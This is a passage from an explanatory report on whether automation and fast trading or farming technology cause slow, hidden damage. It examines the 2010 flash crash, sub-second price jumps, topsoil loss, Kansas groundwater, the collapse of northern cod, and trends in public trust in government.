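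Prices were already volatile that day, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast that meant selling.

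High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They rarely hold anything for long, and they soon passed contracts back and forth among themselves, which the regulators called "hot potato" trading. This raised the volume, and under the 9 per cent rule a higher volume meant more selling. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the rule required 1,800 sales. If programs doubled the volume by reselling the same contracts, the rule required 3,600, even though no new buyers had arrived.

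By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. At 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

Many individual shares kept falling. Some small investors had placed orders to sell if a price dropped below a set level, and there were now few buyers to fill them. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices that differed by at least 60 per cent from those at 2:40. CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange, reports that shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the futures had steadied. By 3:08 the futures were nearly back to their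 earlier price, and most shares were trading at sensible prices again.

Part of this story is still disputed. The data company Nanex blamed delays in the price feeds and argued that the fund's program had only waited for buyers to come to it. A later study cited by Kirilenko and colleagues found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which accept whatever price is available.

The crash is weaker evidence against speed than its name suggests. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders kept the same trading pattern during the price fall as on the three previous days. The intermediary firms in the E-mini market never held more than 6,000 contracts in total, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. The size of the sale and the instruction to sell regardless of price seem to have mattered at least as much as the speed of the other traders. Thirteen minutes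 also passed between the first sale and the pause, long enough for a person to stop a program. Regulators then needed almost five months to work out what had caused the crash.

### Price jumps that last less than a second

Smaller events happen too fast for people to react. Johnson and colleagues searched US share prices between January 2006 and February 2011 for cases where a price changed in the same direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8 per cent in total, within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 cases, or about 14 per trading day, some of which were over in 25 milliseconds.

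The argument that machines cause these events rests on how their sizes are distributed. For events longer than a second, the sizes fitted a power law, in which larger moves are progressively rarer, a pattern researchers often find in slower price movements too. When Johnson and colleagues included shorter events, the fit broke down, starting at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for upward spikes. They inferred that the market changes from a mixture of people and machines to machines alone at shorter durations, because these thresholds are close to human reaction times.

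They explained the change with a model in which N traders choose among strategies based on the last m price movements. The number of different strategies is 2^(m+1), and the ratio that matters is

η = 2^(m+1)/N

When η (eta) is above 1, there are more strategies than traders, and few traders do the same thing at once. Very fast programs have to be simple, which makes m small and pushes η below 1. Many programs then share a strategy and trade as a crowd. With 1,000 traders and an m of 12, there are 8,192 strategies, and the model's formula gives a typical price fluctuation of about 30 units. With an m of 3, there are only 16 strategies, and the fluctuation is between 144 and 204 units. Johnson calls these crowds "cyber mobs" in *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), the University of Miami's announcement of the published version.

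The model gives some support to the panarchy concept of revolt, in which synchronised small failures can spread. Adding traders with different strategies makes the jumps in the model smaller, which suggests a remedy.

Johnson and colleagues also suggested a link between the price jumps and the financial crisis of 2008. The ten shares with the most jumps all belonged to financial institutions. Johnson and colleagues compared the jumps to the tiny cracks that can appear in an aircraft's fuselage before it breaks. They come close to saying that fast events wear away something that changes slowly. But the crisis could equally have caused the jumps by making people reluctant to trade bank shares.

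### Whether fast machines cause the jumps

Golub and colleagues blamed market rules instead. They examined 5,140 jumps from the four most volatile months of the same period and found that about 68 per cent began with intermarket sweep orders. A trader can use such an order to buy or sell immediately on one exchange, after sending matching orders to any exchange that shows a better price. But US rules protect only the best price on each exchange, so a large order can use up offer after offer on one exchange while better ones go unused elsewhere. On 7 October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6 per cent in under 400 milliseconds and immediately recovered. Of the 58 trades involved, 57 were marked as sweep orders.

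That mark identifies the type of order, not who sent it, so a fast program may still have been responsible. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, therefore asked whether the jumps required fast programs. They found 5,529 jumps in the shares of large US companies in 2007 and 2008. In about 60 per cent of them, a single market order moved the price by at least half a per cent, and in over 40 per cent, one order alone met the full 0.8 per cent criterion. A person can place such an order. Goldman Sachs had 124 jumps in 2008 and Apple only nine, apparently because Goldman's list of waiting orders had many gaps. Such gaps could explain why financial shares stood out, without any hidden link to the crisis.

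Their records were accurate only to the second, but more precise data have since given similar results. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) studied 100 heavily traded US shares in 2014 and 2021. Prices tended to jump when few orders were waiting, especially just after the main session opened or closed. Henrichs and colleagues think that traders often cancel orders, which leaves gaps, and that a market order then pushes the price across a gap. Both people and programs can cancel orders and place market orders.

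The number of jumps rose from 526 in 2014 to 1,461 in 2021, but 492 of the 2021 jumps, about a third, came on 28 January, and 444 of those were in American Airlines shares. Henrichs and colleagues attribute that day's surge to a short squeeze, in which investors who bet that a price would fall have to buy as it rises. The annual totals are therefore a poor measure of any effect of automation.

Fast traders may still make a price jump worse after something else has started it. Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025), in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, found no evidence that these firms trigger extreme price shocks, but found that they add to the imbalance between buyers and sellers during the shocks. *High-frequency trading during flash crashes* reports that fast traders use up the available offers when they are most needed, and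 that slower traders then buy at the reduced price. Fast traders make trading easier and cheaper in normal times. The FCA, the UK's financial regulator, studied shares of 350 British companies in 2014 and early 2015 and traced the average small crash or rally to another group, firms that trade mainly for clients but may use similar technology.

The evidence is stronger for speed as an amplifier than as a cause, and it comes mostly from programs that follow preset rules. Algorithms handled 92 per cent of US share volume by 2019, according to an estimate cited by Henrichs and colleagues, but that figure covers simple rule-based programs as well as AI. These studies use prices from 2021 or earlier, so they can't show how the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 trade. The crowding model gives a reason for concern if many firms come to rely on the same few AI models, because those firms might make the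 same trades at once. But more capable systems could use more varied strategies, which would reduce that risk.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker halts trading automatically when prices move too far. The one that stopped the E-mini's fall was set to act when a chain of orders would push the price more than 6 index points in either direction. During the pause, traders can place, change or cancel orders, but no trades go through. The exchange then sets a new price by auction, as it does each morning. The pause gives buyers time to return. The E-mini's price did begin to recover afterward, but one case isn't enough to show that it would have kept falling without the pause.

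The New York Stock Exchange's own safeguard worked less well. It slowed trading in shares such as Accenture and Procter & Gamble, but CME Group notes that brokers' orders then moved to other exchanges, where there may have been fewer buyers. The E-mini trades on only one exchange, so that exchange could stop all trading in it. The shares had a scale mismatch because the safeguard covered only one of the many exchanges where they traded.

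Regulators have since extended the idea of circuit breakers. *Cool Trading* (Borch, 2018) describes a US rule that suspends trading in a security if its price moves too far from its average over the previous five minutes. Other circuit breakers halt whole markets to stop a fall in one from spreading to the rest.

These rules limit how far a price can fall, but they have not ended sudden crashes. The pound lost almost 10 per cent against the dollar in a flash crash in October 2016, and US shares had another large flash crash in February 2018. Braun and colleagues cite research that found the number of large one-minute price moves in US shares fell only slightly between 2001 and 2013, but those figures end too early to test the present rules well.

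Governments have also tried to slow trading permanently. In 2012 the European Parliament backed a rule that would have made traders keep each order open for at least half a second, but negotiators later dropped it. China forbids investors to sell a share on the day they buy it.

A five-second pause can help a market because buyers can return in that time. On the toy farm, the soil would take 41 years to return to its starting value even if all input stopped in year 135.

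### Quick recovery and lasting damage

In 2010 the fast variable, price, was almost back to normal 36 minutes after the fund started selling. Some investors lost money permanently. Nasdaq cancelled only trades more than 60 per cent away from the market price, so under that rule someone who had sold at half price could not undo the sale. Smaller jumps are less reversible than the big crash. In about 30 per cent of the cases that Braun and colleagues examined, the price had recovered less than a fifth of the change after 100 trades. But a new price may be the right one, and one investor's loss is often another's gain, so any damage to the market itself would have to be in a variable that changes more slowly than price.

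In 2017, Victor Galaz, then at the Stockholm Resilience Centre, and the political scientist Jon Pierre used the term "hyperfunctionality" for cases where one part of a system performs its function so intensely that it harms the whole. They borrowed the term from medicine, where an overactive gland may be unharmed itself but flood the rest of the body with a hormone. Trading algorithms make financial decisions far faster than any other economic actor can. They may make trading cheaper and easier while undermining the stability of the financial system and people's trust in it.

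The idea is useful because the usual market figures, such as trading costs and volume, can improve while harm occurs elsewhere. But Galaz and Pierre did not measure trust. Kirilenko and colleagues mention a survey from June 2010, a few weeks after the crash, in which over 80 per cent of US retail financial advisers blamed it on too much reliance on computers and high-frequency trading. The survey does not show whether the advisers or their clients trusted markets less, or for how long.

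The number of patient traders willing to buy in a crash may be another slow variable. If they buy when fast traders stop, they are a reserve that hardly matters on an ordinary day, like the extra seed-dispersing animals in a forest. Automation could shrink this reserve if competition from faster programs made patient trading unprofitable. But traders who stay can buy shares cheaply in a crash, so the reserve might maintain itself. This is an inference, and testing it would require many years of records showing who buys during crashes.

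Markets may also break down differently from lakes. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* examined three US and two European markets and found that they did not recover more slowly from shocks before a crash, although a system near a tipping point should. Variability did rise beforehand, but a simple model suggested that the cause was stronger random shocks rather than an approaching tipping point.

### From commodity trading to soil and forests

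Fast trading could also damage slow variables outside finance. The proposed chain is that algorithms make the prices of crops and other commodities more volatile, and farmers and companies respond by changing how they use land, which damages soil or forest. Galaz and colleagues described part of this chain in a 2015 article for ecologists.

There is good evidence for the first link. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Banking for ecologists* describes an article that mapped the 20 largest markets for commodity derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of a commodity such as wheat or cocoa. The article found algorithmic trading in all the major ones in the United States, Europe and Asia.

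The effect on prices is less certain. Pension funds and hedge funds also entered these markets, often with little interest in the crops, so their money, rather than the speed of the algorithms, might explain a rise in volatility. Galaz and colleagues thought concerns about large price swings might be valid, but they left the effects on people's livelihoods and on ecosystems to future research.

The length of the price swings probably matters most for the remaining links. If the price of cocoa falls and recovers within twenty minutes, a farmer who sells a few times a year may never know. A swing that lasts for months could affect what farmers plant and whether they clear more land. If high prices lead farmers to clear forest, a later fall in prices might not undo the damage, because the forest does not grow back in one bad year. To connect this damage to fast trading, researchers would have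 to show that algorithms make the long swings bigger, and none of the work on sub-second jumps does that.

Because algorithms reached different commodity markets at different times, researchers could compare months-long price swings in each market before and after algorithms arrived, then check whether land clearing changed in the regions that grow each crop. They would need to separate the effect of the algorithms from that of the new investors. Policymakers have so far considered both the investors and the speed of trading. In 2014 the European Parliament backed limits on how many contracts a trader can hold in one commodity, however quickly the trader acquires them.

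## Evidence from soil, groundwater and fish stocks

Soil, aquifers and fish stocks are better places than markets to look for slow damage, because they can take decades or centuries to recover, while share prices can recover within an hour. All three have records long enough to examine whether automation raises or lowers the total pressure on them and whether it hides their decline.

Most of the technology in these records does not fully automate decisions. A better nozzle or a sonar set makes each hour of work more productive, but a person still decides how to use it. The evidence is therefore stronger on throughput than on the speed of decisions.

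### Lost topsoil in the US Corn Belt

The A-horizon is the dark upper layer of soil, whose organic matter holds water and nutrients for crops. In *The extent of soil loss across the US Corn Belt*, Thaler, Larsen and Yu (2021) estimated how much of the main US maize and soybean region has lost this layer. Few records describe the soil before farmers first ploughed it, so the researchers looked for places where the subsoil is now at the surface.

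Subsoil contains less carbon than topsoil, so it looks paler in satellite images of bare fields. The dataset *Remote Sensing Derived Topsoil and Agricultural Economic Losses, Midwestern USA* (2020) covers 759 bare fields at 28 sites. Subsoil tended to show on hilltops and ridges, where the ground curves outwards. Researchers then used detailed elevation maps to extend this relationship across about 390,000 square kilometres.

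An estimated 35 per cent (±11 percentage points) of the cultivated land has lost its entire A-horizon. This is estimated to lower crop yields across the region by about 6 per cent and cost farmers $2.8 billion a year. If the whole yield reduction occurs on the stripped land, yields there are about 17 per cent lower. The yield estimate relies on 1982 research into severely eroded soils, so it is less direct than the mapped estimate of soil loss.

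How much erosion a field can sustain depends on how fast new soil forms. That is hard to measure, but the erosion rate before farming gives a rough estimate, since soil that kept a steady depth for thousands of years must have formed about as fast as it eroded. Researchers who sampled 14 native prairies in the Midwest found a median erosion rate of 0.04 millimetres a year. The US Department of Agriculture assumes that the same places can tolerate a loss of 1 millimetre a year, 25 times as much. A field eroding at the official limit loses a centimetre of soil in ten years, which would take 250 years to replace at the prairie rate.

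Actual losses seem to be close to the official limit. Present erosion, estimated from a simulation of the region's soils, is 1.1 kilograms per square metre a year, or a layer slightly less than 1 millimetre thick at a typical soil density. In the simulation, erosion slows as the hills flatten and the eroding soil has less carbon left. The concentration of carbon at the surface would continue to fall, but by only 4.4 per cent over the next century, with no sign of a sudden collapse.

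Harvest figures would not have shown any of this. Better seed, fertiliser and machinery have raised average US maize yields to several times their 1930s level, a rise large enough to hide a 6 per cent loss. These improvements compensated for the loss much as in the toy farm model, except that people made most of them before computers had any part in running a farm.

The official erosion figures were also incomplete. *GloSEM*, a global model of soil erosion, cites Department of Agriculture estimates that water moved 1.59 billion tonnes of US cropland soil in 1982 and 0.96 billion in 2012, a fall of 40 per cent. That improvement may well be real, but ploughing also drags soil downhill, and UMass Amherst's *Corn Belt Farmland Has Lost a Third of its Carbon-Rich Soil* points out that the national assessments leave this out. Bare hilltops suggest that ploughing is a major cause of soil loss, and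 part of that loss went unseen because of what people chose to model.

### What precision farming does to soil

Precision farming uses satellite positioning, sensors and yield maps to vary seed, fertiliser or water within a field. The best evidence concerns nitrogen fertiliser, and much of it is favourable. *Do crop sensors promote improved nitrogen management in grain crops?* (Colaço and Bramley, 2018) reviews field research on sensors that estimate a crop's nitrogen needs from the light its leaves reflect. Reported fertiliser savings ranged from 5 to 45 per cent, with little effect on yield.

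Those savings come largely from trials, where researchers decide how to use the sensor. Galaz and colleagues reported that on working farms, many owners have used such equipment to apply more nitrogen. Both findings can hold because a sensor shows where extra fertiliser would pay, and the owner can use this information either to save money or to increase yield.

A program's goal affects how it treats a hilltop stripped of soil. A program that must keep yield the same across the field would give the hilltop more fertiliser. One that maximises profit might give it less, because the crop there can't use a full dose, and the owner might decide from its maps to put the hilltop under grass. Even with identical sensors and equally rapid decisions, the first program would hide the soil loss, while the second would draw attention to it. This is inferred from how such programs work, and it would be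 fairly easy to test on the fields that Thaler and colleagues mapped.

Tillage probably matters more to the soil than the fertiliser dose. In the simulation of the Midwest, switching entirely to low-intensity tillage, such as planting without ploughing, cut soil movement over a century by about 95 per cent. Cover crops, which farmers grow between cash crops to protect the ground, also help. A meta-analysis of 61 studies in rotations that included maize found that they raised soil carbon by 7.3 per cent on average. Yet in eastern South Dakota, researchers using satellite data found cover crops on only 4 per cent of maize and soybean fields in 2022 and 2023.

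Erosion also depends on what farmers remove from the field. *Soil erosion and lateral carbon fluxes from corn stover-derived biofuel* simulated collecting stover, the stalks and leaves left after harvest, to make fuel. Where maize grew every year without conservation measures, taking two-thirds of the stover tripled erosion, from 2.2 to 6.6 tonnes per hectare a year. With conservation measures, it rose from 1.1 to 3.5. Farmers make these decisions once a season or less often. Automation could reduce erosion if precise steering makes it easier to plant without ploughing, or increase it if better machines make stover cheap to collect.

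Nobody seems to have tracked soil carbon for decades on automated farms and on similar farms without automation. The comparison would have to run that long because changes in soil carbon are slow to show up in measurements. Until then, claims that precision farming depletes soil carbon or builds it up rest on reasoning about incentives.

Schön and colleagues interviewed two experts about farming, and one, who works on food policy, shared the worry about incentives. This expert could imagine AI "supercharging" the rebound effect, so that efficiency leads to unsustainable overproduction. The expert also thought that AI could lock farmers into a tool whose later removal would hurt them, and that most users put profit before sustainability. These are only one person's expectations.

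### Efficient irrigation in Kansas

Groundwater provides a better test, because Kansas meters its irrigation wells. The state lies over part of the High Plains Aquifer, also called the Ogallala, which farms have pumped intensively for decades. In parts of southwestern Kansas, the water table has dropped more than 150 feet. Rain replaces an average of only about 1.2 inches a year across the Kansas part of the aquifer.

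From the late 1990s, the state and federal governments paid up to 75 per cent of the cost of converting to more efficient irrigation equipment. Many farms already used centre pivots, long sprinkler arms that turn around a fixed point. The new version had dropped nozzles, which hang just above the crop so that less water evaporates or blows away. About 85 per cent of the water from a standard pivot reaches the crop, compared with 90 per cent with dropped nozzles. A farmer who changed nothing else could pump about 6 per cent less.

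Pfeiffer and Lin Lawell (2014), in *Does efficient irrigation technology lead to reduced groundwater extraction?*, found that the conversion had increased pumping instead of reducing it, partly because farmers changed their crops. In *Paradox on the plains*, a summary for general readers, Lin (2013) explains that many farmers used the water they had saved to irrigate poorer soils or to grow crops that need more water, such as maize and alfalfa.

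The details come from the 2010 working version by Pfeiffer and Lin, which used records from about 20,000 wells a year between 1996 and 2005. Pfeiffer and Lin used the subsidy money that each county received instead of simply comparing farms, because farmers who already planned to grow more maize may have bought better nozzles for that reason. The money encouraged farmers to convert but should not otherwise have affected what they planted, so the equipment probably caused any extra pumping that accompanied extra subsidy. They allowed for the amount of farmland and how fast the water table was changing, since both might have influenced where the money went.

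They estimated that a 1 per cent increase in the share of land under dropped nozzles raised pumping per farmed acre by 1.7 per cent, compared with the same increase in standard pivots. For an average county that converts 3,300 acres, they put the extra pumping at about 8,800 acre-feet (an acre-foot would cover an acre to a depth of one foot). That is almost 2.7 extra acre-feet for each converted acre, but the average irrigated acre in their data received only about 0.9 in total, which makes the size of the effect harder to believe than its direction.

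Later work also casts doubt on the direction of the effect. In *Efficiency and Water Use*, Cameron-Harp and Hendricks (2025) examined two changes in irrigation technology and found no significant evidence that greater efficiency increased water use. They showed that a common statistical method can give the wrong sign when farms adopt equipment at different times and its effect changes over the years.

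An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. One farm installs the nozzles in 2000, and its water use drops by a further 20 units in 2002 as its owner learns to use them better. A second farm installs them in 2002 and immediately saves 10 units. If the first farm is used as the comparison, the method's estimate is that the nozzles increased water use by 10 units, even though both farms cut their use.

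The criticism may not fully overturn the earlier estimate, since the 2010 version also relied on the subsidies. Even a finding of no significant increase is disappointing for anyone who expected the equipment to save the aquifer. In the slides for a 2026 talk, *Does Flexibility Save Water?*, Cameron-Harp still cites the 2014 paper as evidence that efficient equipment can raise extraction, and concludes that a technology subsidy does not conserve water unless something also limits total extraction.

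### Sensors and automatic scheduling

A moisture sensor connected to a scheduling program is closer to an automated loop than dropped nozzles, which use water more efficiently but don't control when irrigation happens. Sensors plausibly save water, because farmers who can't see how wet the soil is tend to overwater for fear of losing the crop. Agrilinks describes this habit in a discussion of the Near East and North Africa, where governments promote both sensors and drip irrigation.

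Since 2014, California has spent more than $123 million subsidising sensors, weather-based scheduling, drip irrigation and better pumps. *A Clean SWEEP?* (Picciotto, 2025) compared farms that received the money with similar farms that applied in the same year and region but were not funded. Comparing only applicants removes much of the bias that arises because farmers who volunteer differ from those who don't. The study used satellite data to track how much water each field lost to evaporation and through its plants for up to four years after the farm applied.

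On average, the subsidy made no significant difference to which crops farmers chose or how much water their fields consumed. Successful applicants had predicted savings of 1.07 acre-feet per acre, or 46 per cent of their fields' previous consumption. Some of the gap may come from how savings were measured. If a farm pumps less water and less seeps back underground, its crops' measured consumption stays the same, but the aquifer also gains little.

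The average also combines two opposite effects. Projects that installed micro-irrigation, which delivers small amounts of water close to the plants, cut consumption, while projects without it increased consumption by about as much. The second group included many kinds of equipment, so the result does not show that sensors caused the increase. Farms with access to river or canal water switched to crops that need more water after receiving the subsidy, but farms that relied only on groundwater did not. Picciotto attributes this to California's water rights, which give farmers a reason to use all the surface water they are entitled to.

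### Limits on pumping

In 2013, farmers in part of northwestern Kansas known as Sheridan 6 agreed to a binding limit of 55 inches of water per acre over five years, about 20 per cent less than they had been using. Groundwater use there has since fallen by 34 per cent, according to *Is Irrigation Water Use Efficiency Important* (Golden, Rudnick and colleagues, 2025). K-State (2023) reports that the water table, which used to drop by 2 to 3 feet a year, now drops by 2 to 3 inches. Circle of Blue's *Kansas farmers cut Ogallala water use and still make money* gives a lower figure from 2018, a two-thirds cut in the rate of decline.

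In a small sample from Golden and colleagues, maize fields inside the area yielded almost as much as fields outside, with less water: 218 bushels per acre on 10.3 inches, compared with 220.6 bushels on 13.4 inches. The farms inside earned slightly more per acre. Golden and colleagues warn that the sample is not statistically valid, but other research on the area also found that farmers coped mainly by putting less water on the same land.

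Technology helped once the limit was in place. Iowa Public Radio (2021) describes farmers in the region using soil probes and monitoring their irrigation by phone, and says the water district offered $1,000 to those who would try new equipment. Under a fixed limit, farmers can use more efficient equipment to get a better crop from the same water, but not to pump more. The same sensor might therefore make conservation affordable in a district with a limit but do little for the aquifer in a district without one.

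The length of the accounting period can affect pumping. An ordinary Kansas water right sets a limit for each calendar year, and any unused allowance expires on 31 December. A farmer with a right to 200 acre-feet who needs only 150 in a wet year gains nothing by saving the other 50. Since 2012, farmers have been able to replace five yearly limits with one five-year limit, so they can use water saved in a wet year during a drought.

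Cameron-Harp found that farms that made the swap pumped about 12.5 per cent less a year, on average, than others in the same districts. Some of the reduction continued after the five years ended. Farmers volunteered for the scheme, and about four-fifths of the participants joined in 2012, just after a drought, so part of the fall could have other causes. If the result holds, changing the period over which the rule counts water reduced pumping without new equipment. That would support the view that incentives matter more than speed, but it would also show that a rule's accounting period can be too short for the variable it protects.

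Thousands of monitoring wells track the water level in this aquifer, and every irrigator reports annual use. Buyers of farmland also pay for the water underneath it, with irrigated land in western Kansas costing about 71 per cent more than comparable dry land. No automated system hid the aquifer's decline, and people knew about it for decades before most of them agreed to act. Intensive pumping had spread by the 1970s, but the state did not give farmers a legal way to set their own binding limits until 2012. In 2023 it passed a law that requires districts to plan for areas with 50 years of usable water or less, and those plans were under review in 2026.

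### Northern cod and the misleading catch rate

Fish are harder to count than feet of water in a well, so fisheries scientists often rely on catch per unit of effort, such as tonnes per hour of trawling. The usual assumption is

C/E = qS

C is the catch, E is the fishing effort, S is the stock, and q is the share of the stock that one unit of effort catches. If q stays the same and the catch rate falls by half, the stock has also fallen by half.

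But q can rise as the stock shrinks. Suppose a stock consists of 100 shoals of 1,000 tonnes each and boats can find a shoal quickly with sonar. If only 20 shoals remain, the stock has fallen by 80 per cent, but a boat that finds one can fill its nets as fast as before. Fisheries scientists call this hyperstability. The catch rate falls only when boats start to have trouble finding the last shoals.

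Catches of northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, when large foreign trawlers worked the area. After Canada took control of waters out to 200 nautical miles in 1977, it built up its own offshore fleet and expected the stock to recover. Government scientists relied partly on the fleet's catch rates, which looked good, and overestimated the stock for much of the 1980s. Rose and Kulka (1999) later showed in *Hyperaggregation of fish and fisheries* that the remaining cod had crowded together, so catch rates rose while the stock declined.

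Inshore fishers set traps near the coast and waited for the cod to arrive, so they could not make up for a smaller stock by searching harder. Their catches fell during the 1980s and they complained, but the offshore figures carried more weight.

By 1989 the scientists had realised their mistake and advised a quota of about 125,000 tonnes. The government set it at 235,000 because a deeper cut would have put many people out of work. In July 1992 it closed the fishery, and roughly 30,000 people lost their jobs. By then the spawning stock was around 1 per cent of its size in the early 1960s. Unusually cold water may have contributed to the final collapse, though scientists still disagree about how much. Canada did not reopen the commercial fishery until 2024, with a quota of 18,000 tonnes.

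Cod is the clearest case of a hidden decline among the three variables. The technology helped to hide it, but skippers chose where to fish and ministers set the quota. The decline was visible at least three years before the closure, so the delay after 1989 was a failure of authority rather than measurement.

Cod may also be an extreme case. Harley, Myers and Dunn (2001), in *Is catch-per-unit-effort proportional to abundance?*, compared commercial catch rates with independent surveys of many stocks. They found that the catch rate typically varies with the size of the stock raised to a power between 0.64 and 0.75. With a power of 0.7, the catch rate falls by 38 per cent when the stock halves, and by 80 per cent when the stock falls by 90 per cent. A manager who trusted catch rates would act late but still have some warning.

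### Rising fishing power

Better equipment can distort the catch rate even if the fish don't crowd together. Palomares and Pauly (2019), in *On the creeping increase of vessels' fishing power*, gathered about fifty published estimates of how quickly boats become better at catching fish, helped by stronger engines, satellite navigation and echo sounders. Studies of short periods tended to give higher rates, probably because researchers often study fleets that have just adopted new equipment. Over periods of about 30 years, fishing power grew by around 2.4 per cent a year.

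At that rate, fishing power doubles in

ln 2 / ln 1.024 ≈ 29 years

If a government allowed the same number of boats to fish for the same number of days each year, fishing pressure would therefore double in 29 years. To hold the pressure steady, the government would have to cut fishing days by about 2.3 per cent a year.

The same growth can hide a decline in the stock. If q rises by 2.4 per cent a year while the stock falls by 2.3 per cent, their product stays almost constant, so after 29 years half the fish are gone but the catch per day looks the same as at the start. Better equipment hides the decline here as extra fertiliser did on the toy farm. Scientists can correct for this if they know how fast fishing power is growing, but an error of one percentage point a year in that rate compounds to about a third over 29 years.

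Tuna fleets now automate part of their search for fish. Tuna gather under floating objects, so crews release rafts that drift for months, each with a buoy carrying an echo sounder. The buoy estimates how much fish is underneath and sends the estimate and its position by satellite. A skipper with hundreds of these buoys can steam directly to the most promising raft, and the company can compare rafts across an ocean before a ship leaves port. People still decide where to go and when to set the net.

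The buoys raise fishing power and make the old catch rate a less reliable measure, because the time crews spend searching is no longer a good indicator of fishing effort. They also affect which fish are caught, since rafts attract young bigeye and yellowfin tuna along with skipjack, the small species that makes up most of the catch, and an echo sounder can't reliably tell them apart. Whether the total catch rises depends on the limits governments set. In the Indian Ocean, governments reduced the number of active buoys allowed per ship from 550 to 300 within a few years, but this does not directly limit the catch.

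Skipjack stocks have mostly stayed healthy, so the buoys have not caused a collapse like that of northern cod. They may even help to prevent one. Scientists have begun to use the echo-sounder records to estimate how tuna numbers change, including in places where nobody fishes. As with satellite monitoring of soil, a tool built to serve users can also track the slow variable. But scientists need companies to share the data, which they may not want to do. A biodiversity-data expert told Schön and colleagues that the commercial value of fisheries data and worries about EU quotas discourage both countries and fishers from making it public.

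### Fleets that move on

Local limits work in Sheridan County partly because the farmers can't move their wells. Fishing boats and seafood buyers can go elsewhere, and *Globalization, Roving Bandits, and Marine Resources* (Berkes et al., 2006) describes them with the economist Mancur Olson's term "roving bandits". Unlike a bandit who stays in one place, a roving bandit has no reason to leave people enough to produce something worth stealing next year.

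The main example is the sea urchin, whose roe is a delicacy in Japan. As demand grew and nearby stocks declined, buyers turned to one coast after another around the world. In many places the urchins were scarce before local people had agreed on rules for harvesting them. World landings could still hold up for years because the catch from each new coast replaced what the last had supplied, so a buyer in Tokyo would have seen a steady supply.

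The speed mismatch in the urchin trade does real damage. If a fleet can empty a bay in three years and the community needs five to create and enforce a rule, the rule will come too late even if everyone there wants it. The relevant speed is that of boats, buyers and trade routes rather than microsecond decisions, since the trade spread with divers and air freight. The trade also has a scale mismatch, because buyers operate across oceans while rules apply only within local or national boundaries. Software that finds the next profitable stock sooner would presumably make both problems worse, but shared records of landings could let the next community prepare before the buyers arrive.

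The table puts the cases side by side. "Pressure" means the total demand on the slow variable.

| Variable | Loop or technology | Effect on pressure | Evidence of hidden decline | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn Belt topsoil | Ploughing, with better seed and fertiliser making up for lost soil | Raised far above the natural rate, though water erosion has fallen | Strong: yields rose, and official figures left out tillage erosion | Farming practice, mostly before automation |
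| Soil on precision farms | Sensors and maps that guide fertiliser | Lower in many trials, higher on some farms | None either way, for lack of long soil records | How owners use the equipment |
| Kansas groundwater | More efficient nozzles | Disputed: Pfeiffer and Lin Lawell found an increase, Cameron-Harp and Hendricks no significant one | Weak: the state meters wells and tracks water levels | Water rights, crop choice and slow agreement on limits |
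| Water use on Californian farms | Subsidised sensors, scheduling and drip irrigation | No average change | Not tested | Mixed equipment and water rights |
| Northern cod | Trawlers with sonar, directed by people | Raised | Strong: catch rates rose as the stock fell | High quotas and poor stock estimates, perhaps with cold water |
| Tropical tuna | Rafts with echo-sounder buoys | Fishing power raised; total catch depends on limits | Possible: the usual catch rate has become less reliable | Automation adds to fishing power, and weak limits let it raise the catch |
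| Sea urchins | Buyers and divers who move from coast to coast | Raised | Strong for distant buyers, weaker for local people | Mobility and global demand |

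## Evidence on institutional trust

Researchers have to measure trust in an institution by asking people, because they can't measure it directly as they can the carbon in a soil sample. Pollsters in the United States have asked much the same question about trust since 1958, long enough to check Holling's assumption that trust changes slowly.

### How fast trust moves

*Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) compiles polls on trust in the US government for the Pew Research Center. The share of people who trust the government in Washington to do what is right "just about always" or "most of the time" fell from 77 per cent in 1964 to 17 per cent in September 2025.

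Most of the loss of trust came early, and trust has recovered twice since. The table uses only the National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, because pollsters' results often differ. In October 2011, for example, two polls taken about two weeks apart measured trust at 20 and 10 per cent.

| Period | Trust at start and end | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1964–1980 | 77 to 25 per cent | −3.3 points |
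| 1980–1984 | 25 to 44 per cent | +4.8 points |
| 1984–1994 | 44 to 22 per cent | −2.2 points |
| 1994–2002 | 22 to 55 per cent | +4.1 points |
| 2002–2012 | 55 to 22 per cent | −3.3 points |

Trust rose faster than it fell in this series, contrary to the common assumption that it is easier to lose than to regain. But two recoveries in one country can't establish a rule. The terrorist attacks of September 2001 explain part of the second recovery, although trust had already gained 22 points between 1994 and 2000. Trust never returned to its 1964 level, and since 2012 it has stayed between 14 and 27 per cent. Hysteresis could produce a long slump like this, but so could a series of governments that people had good reason to dislike.

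Trust can also change very quickly, much faster than soil organic matter. In polls by CBS and the *New York Times*, trust in the US federal government rose from 31 per cent in January 2001 to 55 per cent in late October, after the September 11 attacks, and fell back to 38 per cent by the following July.

A steady average can hide large, opposite changes among groups. Between May 2024 and September 2025, a period that included a change of president, national trust in government fell by only 5 points, although it fell from 35 to 9 per cent among Democrats and rose from 11 to 26 per cent among Republicans. Partnership for Public Service's *The State of Public Trust in Government 2025* (2025) describes a similar partisan swing, but found that 31 per cent of Democrats still trusted the government. This large gap between surveys suggests that the reported level of trust depends heavily on how pollsters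 ask about it.

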